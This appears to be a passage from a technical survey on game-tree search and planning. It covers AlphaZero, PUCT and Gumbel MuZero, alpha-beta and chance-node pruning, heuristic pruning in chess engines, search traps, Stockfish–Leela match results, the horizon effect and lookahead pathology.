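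AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, showed how selective such a search can be. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, according to *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The 2017 preprint had given 80,000 and 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none in the first match of 100 games, then won 155 and lost 6 in a later match of 1,000. The rest were draws. As with AlphaGo and Deep Blue, the position counts overstate the saving in computation, because AlphaZero's neural network needed much more computation per position than the hand-written formula Stockfish used at the time. Stockfish's developers have since replaced that formula with a small neural network.

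A prior doesn't remove the worst case, because it can be wrong or uninformative. Orseau and Munos applied the chain argument to AlphaZero's rule with equal priors for stopping and continuing and c = 4. They calculated that the search would need more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations for a chain of 20 decisions. This assumes that Q is a plain average of the chain's rewards, so a value network that recognised the distant reward would change the result.

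### When there are few simulations

UCB1 was designed for a gambler who loses money on every poor choice, whereas a planner can simulate bad actions without harm because only its final recommendation counts. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue on such grounds that UCT is unlikely to be the best Monte Carlo search for an agent that plans one decision at a time. Jonsson and colleagues accordingly treat the choice at the root as a problem of identifying the best action. Their algorithm, MDP-GapE, keeps upper and lower bounds on each action's value. It directs simulations at the action that currently looks best and its strongest alternative, and stops when the alternative can't be better by more than a chosen margin. The bound on the number of simulations it needs is still exponential in the horizon.

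PUCT has its own trouble when the budget is small. Suppose three moves have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values 0, 0 and 1, and the search has two simulations. It tries the first move and then the second, finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them. An agent that skipped the search and drew a move from the prior would have averaged 0.2. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, identified this failure and proposed a replacement, Gumbel MuZero. (MuZero is AlphaZero's successor, which learns its own model of the environment.)

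Gumbel MuZero first chooses which moves to consider. For each move, it draws an independent random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. It then keeps the m moves with the highest totals, which is the same as drawing m different moves at random in proportion to the prior. In the example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time.

It then divides the simulations by *sequential halving*. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, it gives each candidate one simulation and discards half of them, gives the remaining eight two each and halves again, then gives four moves four each and the last two moves eight each. It ranks the moves by

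g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a))

where σ is an increasing function that sets how much the measured values count.

If the values are exact and the search compares all m candidates by their full score, g + log P + σ(Q), its choice is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the prior. Let A be the candidate with the highest g + log P, and B the one with the highest full score. Taken alone, A is a random draw from the prior. Since B's g + log P is no higher than A's, its σ(Q) must be at least as high for its full score to be the highest. Because σ is increasing, B is therefore worth at least as much as A. Danihelka and colleagues reported that the method matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and did much better than its predecessors when simulations were few. In 9×9 Go, it learned with as few as two simulations per move.

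Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) had approached the same weakness from another direction in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. PUCT always raises the count of the highest-scoring action, which lowers its bonus, so over time it pushes all the scores toward a common level α. Setting each score equal to α and solving for the visits gives the share of visits that each action should have:

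share of a = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)), with λ = c √N / (k + N)

Here k is the number of actions, N is the total number of visits, and α is the value that makes the shares add up to 1. These shares are exactly the policy that maximises average Q minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the prior. The penalty shrinks as N grows, so the prior dominates at first and the measured values dominate later.

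In the earlier table, λ is 0.32 and α is 0.51. The ideal policy's shares are therefore 47%, 46% and 6%, while the visit shares are 67%, 27% and 7%. The visit counts do not yet fully reflect the second action's good results, which is why the next seven simulations would go to it. Counts can only change by whole simulations, so they follow the ideal policy poorly when there are few simulations. Grill and colleagues calculated the policy directly from the values and used it in place of the counts, both to act and to train the network. This version reliably outperformed the original in their tests.

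### Sharing states between branches

All of these methods build a tree, in which every branch needs simulations of its own. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, propose a planner for continuous problems, such as robot control, that shares its samples instead. At each step ahead it draws one common layer of C possible states, and it evaluates every candidate action from the previous layer against all of them. An action gives each sampled state s′ the weight

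p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′)

where p is the probability density of reaching s′ by that action and q is the density from which the planner drew the layer. The action's value is the weighted average over the layer.

Suppose the layer holds three states worth 2, 5 and 8, and ignore rewards and discounting. An action with weights 3, 1 and 0 has an estimated value of (3×2 + 1×5) / 4 = 2.75, and the same three states give an action with weights 0, 1 and 3 an estimated value of 7.25. With five actions, layers of 10 states and six steps, the whole graph holds 60 sampled states and needs 2,550 weighted terms, whereas the sparse-sampling tree has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ leaves.

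Ten states per layer would give poor estimates, so the theoretical result concerns how many the planner needs. For a horizon of T steps and a permitted loss of ε at the root, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that a number of samples proportional to T⁵/ε² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the samples by about 32, whereas it squares the cost of sparse sampling. The proof requires that

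- there are finitely many actions and the planner tries all of them;
- the values at the last layer are exact;
- the planner can calculate the density p;
- no weight ever exceeds a limit d, which itself grows no faster than a power of T.

The limit on the weights excludes the binary tree with one hidden reward. In that tree, each action leads with certainty to a different state, so the layer t steps down has 2^t states. No matter how the planner samples that layer, some state has a probability of at most 1/2^t, so its weight can reach 2^t. The new theorem therefore doesn't contradict the old lower bound. It covers problems in which many actions lead to overlapping sets of states, as small changes in a robot's motor force do. A further theorem doesn't require a finite list of actions or exact densities, but it shows only that some sufficient budget exists.

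Even polynomial guarantees can require a lot of computation. With six steps, five actions, rewards up to 1, d = 2, a permitted loss of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit formula requires about 14 million states per layer. Where the paper gives a range, the experiments used 256 to 2,048 states per layer, and a simulated steering task with an eight-dimensional state used 512.

In that steering task, a simple controller guided the planner, and the researchers made the controller progressively less suitable. Graph Sparse Sampling used at most 0.7 seconds per decision and did as well as or better than two MCTS planners given up to a second. In a lunar-landing task, the tree planners were strongest at short time limits, but their average results declined with more time, while the graph planner's remained stable. A third test, with a robot arm, compared the graph planner only with the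 controller that guided it. The comparison with MCTS also partly reflects differences in software, since the graph planner's regular layers suit graphics processors and the tree planners ran in a separate implementation. None of the tests included a search with a trained policy prior and value network.

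## Which pruning rules still work with learned estimates

*Sound pruning* discards a branch only when nothing in it could change the result of the search. *Heuristic pruning* discards or neglects branches that the program judges unlikely to matter. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, neglects moves that have done badly in a few simulations, even though those simulations may have been misleading. Chess programmers developed both kinds of pruning for hand-written evaluation formulas, and learned estimates affect the two differently.

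### Alpha-beta on nine leaves

Alpha-beta pruning is the best-known sound rule. Several researchers invented it independently in the 1950s and 1960s. It tracks two scores during the search. *Alpha* is the minimum score the maximizing player can already guarantee, and *beta* is the maximum score the minimizing player can already hold them to.

The earlier minimax example shows how it works, with White's three moves now called A, B and C.

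| White's move | Replies searched | Replies skipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +2, +4 | none | worth +1, so alpha is now +1 |
| B | −7 | +9, +10 | worth at most −7 |
| C | −6 | 0, +3 | worth at most −6 |

Once the search finds that Black can answer B with −7, it can skip the other replies to B, because they could only lower B's value further and White already has +1 from A. The search examines five leaves instead of nine and plays A, as minimax does.

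Beta allows the same kind of pruning where White is choosing. Suppose Black has one reply that holds White to 3, and the search is examining another. If White can answer the second reply with a move worth 5, Black will not play that reply, so the search can skip White's other answers to it.

The saving depends on the order. If the search met Black's replies to B as +10, +9, −7, it would have to examine all three, and in the worst order it examines all nine leaves. In the best order, with the strongest move first at every state, the number of leaves is

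b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For b = 3 and d = 2 this gives the five leaves of the example. To show that a move is best, the search has to consider every alternative to it, but it needs only one good answer to each alternative. The number of branches therefore alternates between b and 1 from ply to ply, and the exponent is halved.

For b = 35 and d = 8, the best case is about 3 million leaves, compared with 2.3 trillion in the full tree. If a network needed a millisecond per leaf, the pruned search would take 50 minutes and the full search about 71 years. A full search of four plies has 1.5 million leaves, so perfect move ordering doubles the depth for about twice the work.

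### What the guarantee covers

Alpha-beta pruning remains sound with a learned evaluation. It returns the same move as a full minimax search to the same depth with the same leaf values, provided that both break ties in the same way. The proof depends only on comparisons between values, so the values can come from either Shannon's formula or a network, as long as a position gets the same score each time.

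Alpha-beta also inherits every error in the leaf evaluation. Suppose a network scores the −7 reply as +5. The worst reply to B now seems to be +5, so minimax plays B and loses seven points. Alpha-beta plays B as well, because it is guaranteed only to match the full search, which can be wrong when the leaf values are bad.

### Averages and chance events

The cutoff after one bad reply works for minimums because further replies can't raise them, but further replies can raise an average. Suppose all scores lie between −10 and +10. After the first reply to B, its average could still be as high as (−7 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 4.3, which is above A's average of 2.3. The search therefore can't discard B, whose true average turns out to be +4.

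Monte Carlo tree search backs up averages, so alpha-beta's cutoffs don't apply. The averages also depend on how often the search visits each branch, so skipping a branch changes the value the search returns.

In dice games, the correct value to back up at a dice roll is an average over the outcomes, because neither player chooses the roll. Pruning is still possible there if the values have known limits. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) explains the two classic methods, Star1 and Star2, with an example adapted from Ballard, who invented both.

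Suppose alpha is 4, beta is 5, and a move leads to one of three equally likely outcomes with values between −10 and +10. Star1 searches the first outcome and finds it is worth 2. The move is then worth at least (2 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6 and at most (2 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 7.3. Star1 keeps searching because the lower limit is below beta and the upper limit is above alpha. If the second outcome is worth 0 or less, the upper limit falls to at most (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4. Star1 then skips the last outcome, because the move can't beat the alpha value the player already has.

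Star2 first probes each chance outcome by searching only one of the moves that can follow it. If the opponent moves next, the value of that reply is an upper limit on the outcome's value, because the opponent may have a better reply. Suppose a move has three equally likely outcomes, and the probes return 1, 3 and 5. The move is then worth at most their average, 3, so Star2 can discard it without fully searching any outcome if another move is already known to be worth at least 3. If the maximizing player moves next, a probe gives a lower limit instead.

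A learned value function can supply the leaf values for both methods if its output has fixed limits. A network whose last step squeezes every number into the range from −1 to +1 meets this condition, but if a network predicts an unlimited sum of rewards, the designer has to clip its output. The limits also have to be reasonably tight. If the values in the Star1 example could range from −100 to +100, the upper limit after outcomes of 2 and 0 would still be 34, and the search would have to examine the last outcome.

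When there are too many chance outcomes to list, Lanctot and colleagues sample c of them and apply Star1 or Star2 to the sample. With the same samples, the Star1 version returns exactly the same value as an unpruned search, so pruning adds no error beyond that from sampling. Their theorem limits the sampling error only when c is very large. For example, with two actions, three steps and values between −1 and +1, it takes about 6,700 samples per chance event to guarantee an error of at most 0.3 with 95% probability.

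Much smaller samples worked well in practice. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on the games Pig, EinStein Würfelt Nicht!, Can't Stop and Ra. It consistently beat the classic versions with the same search time, and in Ra it could beat an enhanced Monte Carlo tree search.

Forward Search Sparse Sampling, which Walsh, Goschin and Littman introduced in 2010, applies the same idea to the sparse sampling method of Kearns and colleagues. Each state in the sampled tree starts with the lowest and highest possible values as its bounds. Each pass follows the action with the highest upper bound, continues to the sampled next state with the widest gap between its bounds, and tightens the bounds on the way back. The search stops when one action's lower bound is at least as high as every other action's upper bound. For example, if one action has bounds of 6 and 7 and the only other action has bounds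 of 2 and 5.5, the search can stop because exploring the rest of the sampled tree could not change the choice.

### Planning without an opponent

An agent that plans alone chooses the highest-value action at every step. It shouldn't drop a branch just because the first path through it is poor, since another path may be better and no opponent can block it. Sound pruning therefore requires an *optimistic bound*, a number that the branch's value is guaranteed not to exceed.

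Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so no state is worth more than 10. If the agent has found a path worth 7, it can safely discard a branch that has yielded no reward in its first four steps, because that branch is worth at most 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. After only three such steps the limit is about 7.3, so the agent has to keep the branch.

A learned estimate is usually a best guess and gives no such limit. If a network values the state after those three steps at 3, the branch seems to be worth only 2.2. Discarding it for that reason is heuristic pruning, since the true value could be as high as 7.3. The test would be sound again if the designer added the network's largest error to its estimate, but the designer would need to know that error for every state in the branch.

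In route planning, the search method A\* finds a shortest route if its estimate of the remaining distance never exceeds the true distance. The straight-line distance meets this condition. A trained network's estimates may be closer on average but too long for some towns, and then A\* can return a longer route than necessary.

### Heuristic pruning in chess programs

Alpha-beta needs good *move ordering* to approach its best case. Programs usually search one ply deep, then two, then three, and start each round with the best move from the previous one. They try captures early, followed by quiet moves that have produced cutoffs elsewhere in the tree. These are guesses, but a bad one only slows the search down. A policy network could supply the order too, and alpha-beta would still return the minimax result however bad the network's probabilities were.

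Even with perfect move ordering, an eight-ply search has 3 million leaves, so chess programs also use pruning rules that can change the result. In *null-move pruning*, the program skips the current player's turn and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the score is still at least beta, the program cuts off the branch, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well as passing. In the best case for alpha-beta, searching two fewer plies reduces the number of leaves by a factor of about 35. The assumption fails in *zugzwang*, a position in which every legal move does harm and the player would rather pass.

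*Late move reductions* rely on the move order. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If the shallow search gives a late move a score no higher than alpha, the program drops the move. Otherwise, it searches the move again at full depth. This second search catches late moves that were scored too high, but the program never rechecks the moves it dropped, so it can miss a sacrifice whose benefit appears just beyond the reduced depth.

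Both rules compare search scores with alpha or beta, so they run unchanged when a network supplies the leaf values. Neither rule is sound, with or without a network, but a network can make their mistakes rarer if its estimates account for threats that a shallow search would miss.

### Learned policies as pruning rules

In Monte Carlo tree search, a policy prior can affect which moves are searched as well as their order. Under PUCT, a move's exploration bonus is proportional to its prior, so a move with a very low prior may get no visits.

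Suppose c = 1.5, the leading move has a value of 0.5, and an unvisited move starts with a value of 0. The unvisited move gets its first simulation when its bonus, 1.5 × P × √N, reaches 0.5, where P is the move's prior and N is the number of visits to the state. If we ignore the leader's own bonus, which is small by then, this takes about 1,100 visits when P is 0.01 and about 111,000 when P is 0.001. If the first simulation also returns 0, the move gets its second when N is four times as large.

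Few states get enough visits for the search to try their unlikely moves. Visits become sparser deeper in the tree, so even in a large search, the replies two plies below the root may share only a few hundred simulations. During training, AlphaZero mixed random noise into the priors so that unlikely moves were more likely to be searched, but only at the root. Deeper in the tree, a low prior worked much like pruning, but without any proof that the move was irrelevant.

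Some agents never list all their actions. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has 10 million possible commands. Sampled MuZero, which Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2021, draws K actions in each state from a learned policy or a related distribution and searches only those. It multiplies each sampled action's prior by the action's share of the draws and divides by the probability of drawing it. Without this correction, the policy would count twice, once in the draw and again in the prior.

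An action with probability p is missing from K independent draws with probability (1 − p)^K. With K = 20, the search misses an action of probability 0.05 about 36% of the time and one of probability 0.01 about 82% of the time. A larger search doesn't lower these rates unless K also grows.

*Progressive widening* lets the list grow. After v visits to a state, the search may consider at most

k = ⌈C v^α⌉

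actions, where C and α are constants that the designer chooses (this α has nothing to do with alpha-beta). With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the search considers 10 actions after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. In Go it would take about 62,000 visits to admit all 250 moves. Every action eventually gets its turn if the visits continue, but in a state with few visits, the result depends on which actions come first.

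Lanctot and colleagues describe a double version that applies the same formula to chance outcomes. At each chance event, the search draws an outcome. If the outcome is new and the list of outcomes has room, the search adds it. Otherwise, it chooses one already on the list. Without this limit, a search in a game with thousands of possible outcomes would keep reaching new states and never build a deep tree below any of them.

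### One neglected reply

Neglecting a branch does the most harm when it contains the only reply that refutes a line. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They call a position a *level-k trap* if the player who has just moved into it faces a forced loss within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the previous position always detects the trap.

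Such traps are common in chess. In roughly 12% of positions taken 47 plies into 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less. Ramanujan and colleagues consider such traps very unlikely in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the winner and games seldom end abruptly.

They then gave UCT, the version of Monte Carlo tree search without a policy prior, about as much search as minimax would need to detect the trap. The table shows its estimates for four positions, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The move into the trap should always get −1.

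| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap below its best move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. More search did not reliably fix this. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT in the trap and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It soon recognized the level-3 trap. For levels 5 and 7, the estimate generally stayed above −0.15, although some level-7 runs found the forced win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time looking more than five plies ahead, after the game was already decided.

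One winning reply among many harmless ones hardly changes an average, and the win is harder to find in a deeper trap. The opponent has to find two moves in a level-3 trap and three in a level-5 trap. If only one of 30 moves works each time, choosing at random finds the whole sequence once in 900 attempts at level 3 and once in 27,000 at level 5. UCT does better than random choice only after it has found a win.

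These estimates come from a handful of positions, but later work supports the general point. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that UCT remained weak in chess compared with a shallow minimax search, even with a good evaluation formula. It also found many *soft traps* in grandmaster games, which are positions where a bad move leads to a serious disadvantage but not a forced loss. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to measure how often a wrong move changes which side is ahead. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move did so. The measure ignores draws and counts a slip from slightly better to slightly worse, so it overstates how many of these moves lose.

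The weakness depends on the game. Ramanujan and Selman found in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* that UCT and minimax both play Mancala well with little tuning. The weakness also depends on the prior, and none of these UCT experiments included one. If a policy network gives the refuting reply a probability of 0.5, the search will try that reply first. If the network gives it 0.001, the search may do worse than plain UCT, which tries every reply at least once.

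A search can avoid the averaging by backing up maxima and minima while still growing its tree selectively. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) describes such a program, Athénan, which learns a value function through self-play and needs no policy. Its search follows the line that currently looks best for both sides, scores every move at the end of that line, and backs up the best score for whoever is choosing. If one of the new replies scores −0.9, the position immediately gets that value. A refutation that looks bad at first can still go unexplored, because the search follows replies with better scores.

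Athénan also does some sound pruning. Once it has proved a position's result, for instance by finding a certain win for the player to move, it marks the position as resolved and stops searching it. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave credit Athénan with 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs, and with stronger play than AlphaZero in many games. They are describing their own system, and the medal count also depends on which programs entered.

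### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Matches between the chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero test the approaches against each other. Stockfish uses alpha-beta with null-move pruning, late move reductions and a small neural network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses Monte Carlo tree search with a much larger network that supplies both values and priors. They have met in many 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The table uses results from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

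| Final | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5–46.5 |
| August–October 2020 | 18 | 73 | 9 | 54.5–45.5 |
| August–October 2023 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 |
| May–June 2024 | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57–43 |
| October 2024–January 2025 | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| June–September 2025 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 |

Leela won the final that ended in April 2020 by 52.5 to 47.5, but it did not reach the final in the January to April 2026 season. In that season's qualifying league, Stockfish scored 35 points, a newer engine called Reckless scored 34 and Leela scored 31, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish then beat Reckless by 59 to 41 in the final.

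Accounts of the matches explain little of this in terms of search. Chessdom reports scores and playing styles without a technical explanation. In the autumn 2020 final, Leela won fewer of its superior positions than Stockfish did. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a post on the personal blog My TCEC Experience, mentions that Leela lost one drawn position on time, probably because of a bug. That loss accounts for little of the 15-win margin.

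The time each evaluation takes is a more substantial difference. Stockfish adopted its network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", in 2020. The inputs record which piece stands on which square, and the first layer adds together lists of learned numbers, one for each piece on the board. A typical move changes only two inputs, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches, so the program subtracts one list and adds another instead of adding up about 30 lists again. The remaining layers are small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

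Leela's network needs far more computation per position than Stockfish's and runs on graphics processors. The Leela Chess Zero project's record lists a network called BT4 for the 2024 final. Such a network can recognize patterns that a small one misses, which compensates for examining fewer positions. But Stockfish's faster evaluation lets it check many more replies, which helps when a single overlooked reply can decide the game.

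This fits the results, but the matches don't isolate the effect of the search. Stockfish had already beaten Leela in the summer of 2020, while still using a hand-written formula to evaluate positions. The engines run on different hardware, and much of Stockfish's search relies on heuristic pruning that its developers have tuned over many years. The evaluations are not independent either, because Stockfish's developers train its network on data from the Leela project.

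## When searching deeper helps and when it hurts

Pruning lets a program search deeper in the same time, and in chess deeper search has nearly always improved play. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson measured the gain by having his chess machine Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths. Between 3 and 9 plies, each extra ply added about 200 points on the Elo scale, the rating system of competitive chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% of the available points on average.

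Monty Newborn suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If searching one more ply takes about 5.5 times as long, or roughly two and a half doublings, each ply should add about 250 points. Belle's gains fit this estimate at 4 to 6 plies but fell below it at greater depths.

Establishing that the gains shrink took many more games. In 2000, Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, mostly in matches between neighbouring depths from 5 to 12 plies. The decline in gains was statistically significant at the 95% level. Hobbyists have since fitted curves to the gain per ply for other programs. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, the fit for the program Fruit is 551 × d^−0.724 points at depth d, or about 150 points at 6 plies and 90 at 12. Gains can still be large at greater depths. In another thread, *Diminishing return*,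 the program ProDeo gained 93 points by searching 15 plies instead of 14, but the result comes from about 100 games and is uncertain by 60 or 70 points either way.

An extra ply can improve play only if it changes the chosen move, and such changes become rarer with depth. When researchers ran the program Crafty to depths of up to 20 plies, the chance of a new best move fell exponentially. Guid and Bratko repeated such tests with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that this decline depends on how good the position is for the player and on the quality of the evaluation function.

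### The horizon effect

A fixed-depth search can overlook a distant threat or, worse, throw away material to delay the threat beyond the search depth. Berliner (1973) named this the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search.

In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) explains an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and nothing can save it. The program searches three plies and then follows any captures.

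- **White retreats the bishop at once.** Black attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop takes the pawn. That makes three plies. The program follows the captures, finds that Black recaptures, and scores the line as a bishop lost for a pawn.
- **White first pushes a central pawn to attack a knight.** Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which again makes three plies. Black's next move would be the same pawn attack on the bishop, but it isn't a capture, so the program never examines it. The line scores as the loss of one pawn.

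The program therefore pushes the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, so the program gives up a rook for a less valuable piece, which delays the loss again. Black can still win the bishop afterward.

In another of Friedel's positions, Black can win easily by letting White capture a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead pushed four pawns, one after another, into the path of the attacking bishop, and lost all four pawns and the win. Modern programs find a forced checkmate there in a second or two, so searching deeper solves the problem in this case.

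Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes an advantage too early because the better way of taking it lies beyond its search horizon.

### Quiescence search and its replacements

The usual remedy is *quiescence search*, the extra search of captures in Berliner's example. It puts into practice Shannon's idea of continuing until a position is stable. In its simplest form, the program replaces the evaluation V(s) of a leaf with

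q(s) = max( V(s), max over captures of −q(s′) )

Each score is from the viewpoint of the player about to move, so the minus sign converts the opponent's score to the player's. V(s) is among the options because the player doesn't have to capture anything. Suppose White's bishop has just taken a pawn that another black pawn protects. Black is one point behind, so V(s) is −1. Recapturing wins three points, so q(s) is +2 if no further captures follow.

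Following only captures keeps this extra search small, but it can miss a quiet pawn move that wins a piece, as in Berliner's example. Programs can also follow checks and other forcing moves, but this makes the search larger.

When a network evaluates the leaves, the remedy for unfinished exchanges depends on the search algorithm. Stockfish still runs a quiescence search and uses its network to compute V. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero have no separate stage for captures. Their networks learn from the results of whole games, which include positions in the middle of exchanges, so they can learn to give less value to a queen that the opponent is about to take. Their Monte Carlo tree search also has no fixed depth. It runs more simulations on lines that look good, and those simulations soon reach the recapture.

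The search horizon can still matter when a network fails to recognize a threat beyond it. In Go, a player can chase doomed stones across the whole board in a sequence called a ladder. Each of the defender's moves seems to keep the stones alive but only adds to the eventual loss. The original AlphaGo's networks received the results of a separate ladder calculation as input.

### Games in which deeper minimax chooses worse

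Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal each found that deeper minimax searches can make worse choices, even when the search follows every branch. This effect is called *lookahead pathology*. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated it in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for studying search algorithms.

The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half. One player cuts vertically and the other horizontally. When one square remains, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. Nau set the probability of a 1 to about 0.382, because with other values one side nearly always has a forced win in a long game. The evaluation function counts the 1s left on the board.

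Nau then changed how the squares get their marks. In the *incremental* version, each branch of the game tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a square is a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. The rules and the evaluation stay the same, but neighbouring squares share most of their path, so they now tend to have the same mark.

The table shows how often minimax chooses correctly with 14 moves left, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. Guessing would be right half the time.

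| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Nau calculated the results for Pearl's game exactly and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games. A 13-ply search stops one move before the end but is always right, because the number of 1s on the two remaining squares already settles who wins. The count of 1s becomes much more accurate near the end, so worse evaluations at greater depth don't explain the decline before 13 ply.

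### Why independent values compound errors

Beal's model shows how evaluation errors build up. It treats every position as a win or a loss and assumes that the evaluation misjudges each leaf with the same probability, say 10%.

Suppose the player to move has two moves, and the evaluation misjudges each one independently with probability 0.1. Minimax takes the better score, so if both moves lose, overrating either one makes the position look won. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one move wins and the other loses, the position looks lost only when the evaluation underrates the winning move and scores the losing move correctly, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If both moves win, the position looks lost only when the evaluation underrates both, which has probability 0.1² = 1%.

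In Pearl's game these cases make up about 38%, 47% and 15% of positions. The average error therefore rises from 10% at the leaves to 11.7% one ply up, and the same calculation gives 14.1% two plies up.

Searching deeper reduces errors when neighbouring positions are alike, because the correct evaluations outweigh the occasional wrong one. If every position in some part of the tree is a win for White, then where Black moves, misjudging either of two moves produces an error, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%. One ply higher, where White moves, both moves must look lost to produce an error, so the rate falls to 0.19² = 3.6%. After two more plies it is 0.5%. In Pearl's game, by contrast, the true values of sibling positions are independent, so wins and losses are mixed throughout the tree.

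Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, gives a different reason why minimax usually works. He replaced Beal's wins and losses with real numbers and added noise of constant size to the evaluation. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so positions near a balanced root are close to balanced, while those further down can be clearly won or lost. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a position worth +0.5 is evaluated as a loss 31% of the time, but a position worth +3 only about 0.1% of the time. Evaluations of deeper leaves are therefore wrong about who is winning less often, which is enough to prevent the pathology in Luštrek's model.

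The pathology returns if the evaluation can take only a few values. Taking maxima and minima removes the extreme values from the tree, so after a few plies only two values might remain, as in Beal's model. A larger branching factor speeds this up, because each backup keeps only one of b values.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined these factors in simulations. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, the pathology is strongest when the branching factor is high, nearby positions have dissimilar values and the evaluation is coarse. Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. In each of the three games, looking further ahead led to worse decisions in some situations.

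Decades of stronger chess programs suggest, however, that the pathology is uncommon in ordinary play. Chess positions usually resemble their neighbours, and some lines end early in checkmate, which gives the search an exact value. When researchers added early endings at random to pathological game trees, the pathology disappeared. The sudden losses that cause trouble for Monte Carlo averages may therefore help minimax.

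### Finding a path on game maps

An agent with no opponent can also do worse when it looks further ahead. Luštrek and Bulitko tested this in *Thinking Too Much* on five maps from a commercial role-playing game. Their agent looks d steps ahead. For each square at the edge of its search, it adds the distance to that square and an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It picks the square with the lowest total and walks all the way there before searching again. The initial estimate ignores walls, so it can be too low but never too high. After each search, the agent raises the estimate for its current square if the search showed it was too low.

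Across 1,000 problems and depths from 1 to 10, searching one step deeper lengthened the path at least once in 92.8% of problems. This test is lenient because a single increase among nine comparisons counts. With the initial estimates, however, a deeper search replaced a correct first move with a wrong one in only 3.9% of squares, so the maps themselves explain little of why deeper search hurts.

Much of the harm from deeper search came from how many steps the agent took before searching again. An agent that looks ten steps ahead and then takes all ten has chosen the last few with little information about what lies beyond them. When the agent searched again after every step, the share of problems in which a deeper search produced a longer path at some depth fell to 39.8%. Paths also became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, but the agent examined up to 4.5 times as many squares per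 problem.

Learning also helped shallow searches more than deep ones, because an agent that sees only a few steps ahead keeps returning to the same squares, where it can use the estimates it has corrected. When Luštrek and Bulitko judged the agent's moves without these corrections, the share of problems in which searching deeper led to more wrong moves fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.

The optimistic estimates also contributed. The agent picks the square with the lowest total, and a larger search gives it more squares to choose from, so it is more likely to pick one whose estimate is far too low. Trained Atari agents have similarly favoured overrated states. When the estimates were instead too high by the same amounts, Luštrek and Bulitko's agent found paths 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. The pathology still occurred in 86.2% of problems, only slightly fewer than before, and severe cases increased. These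 estimates cannot be used in practice because constructing them requires the true distances.

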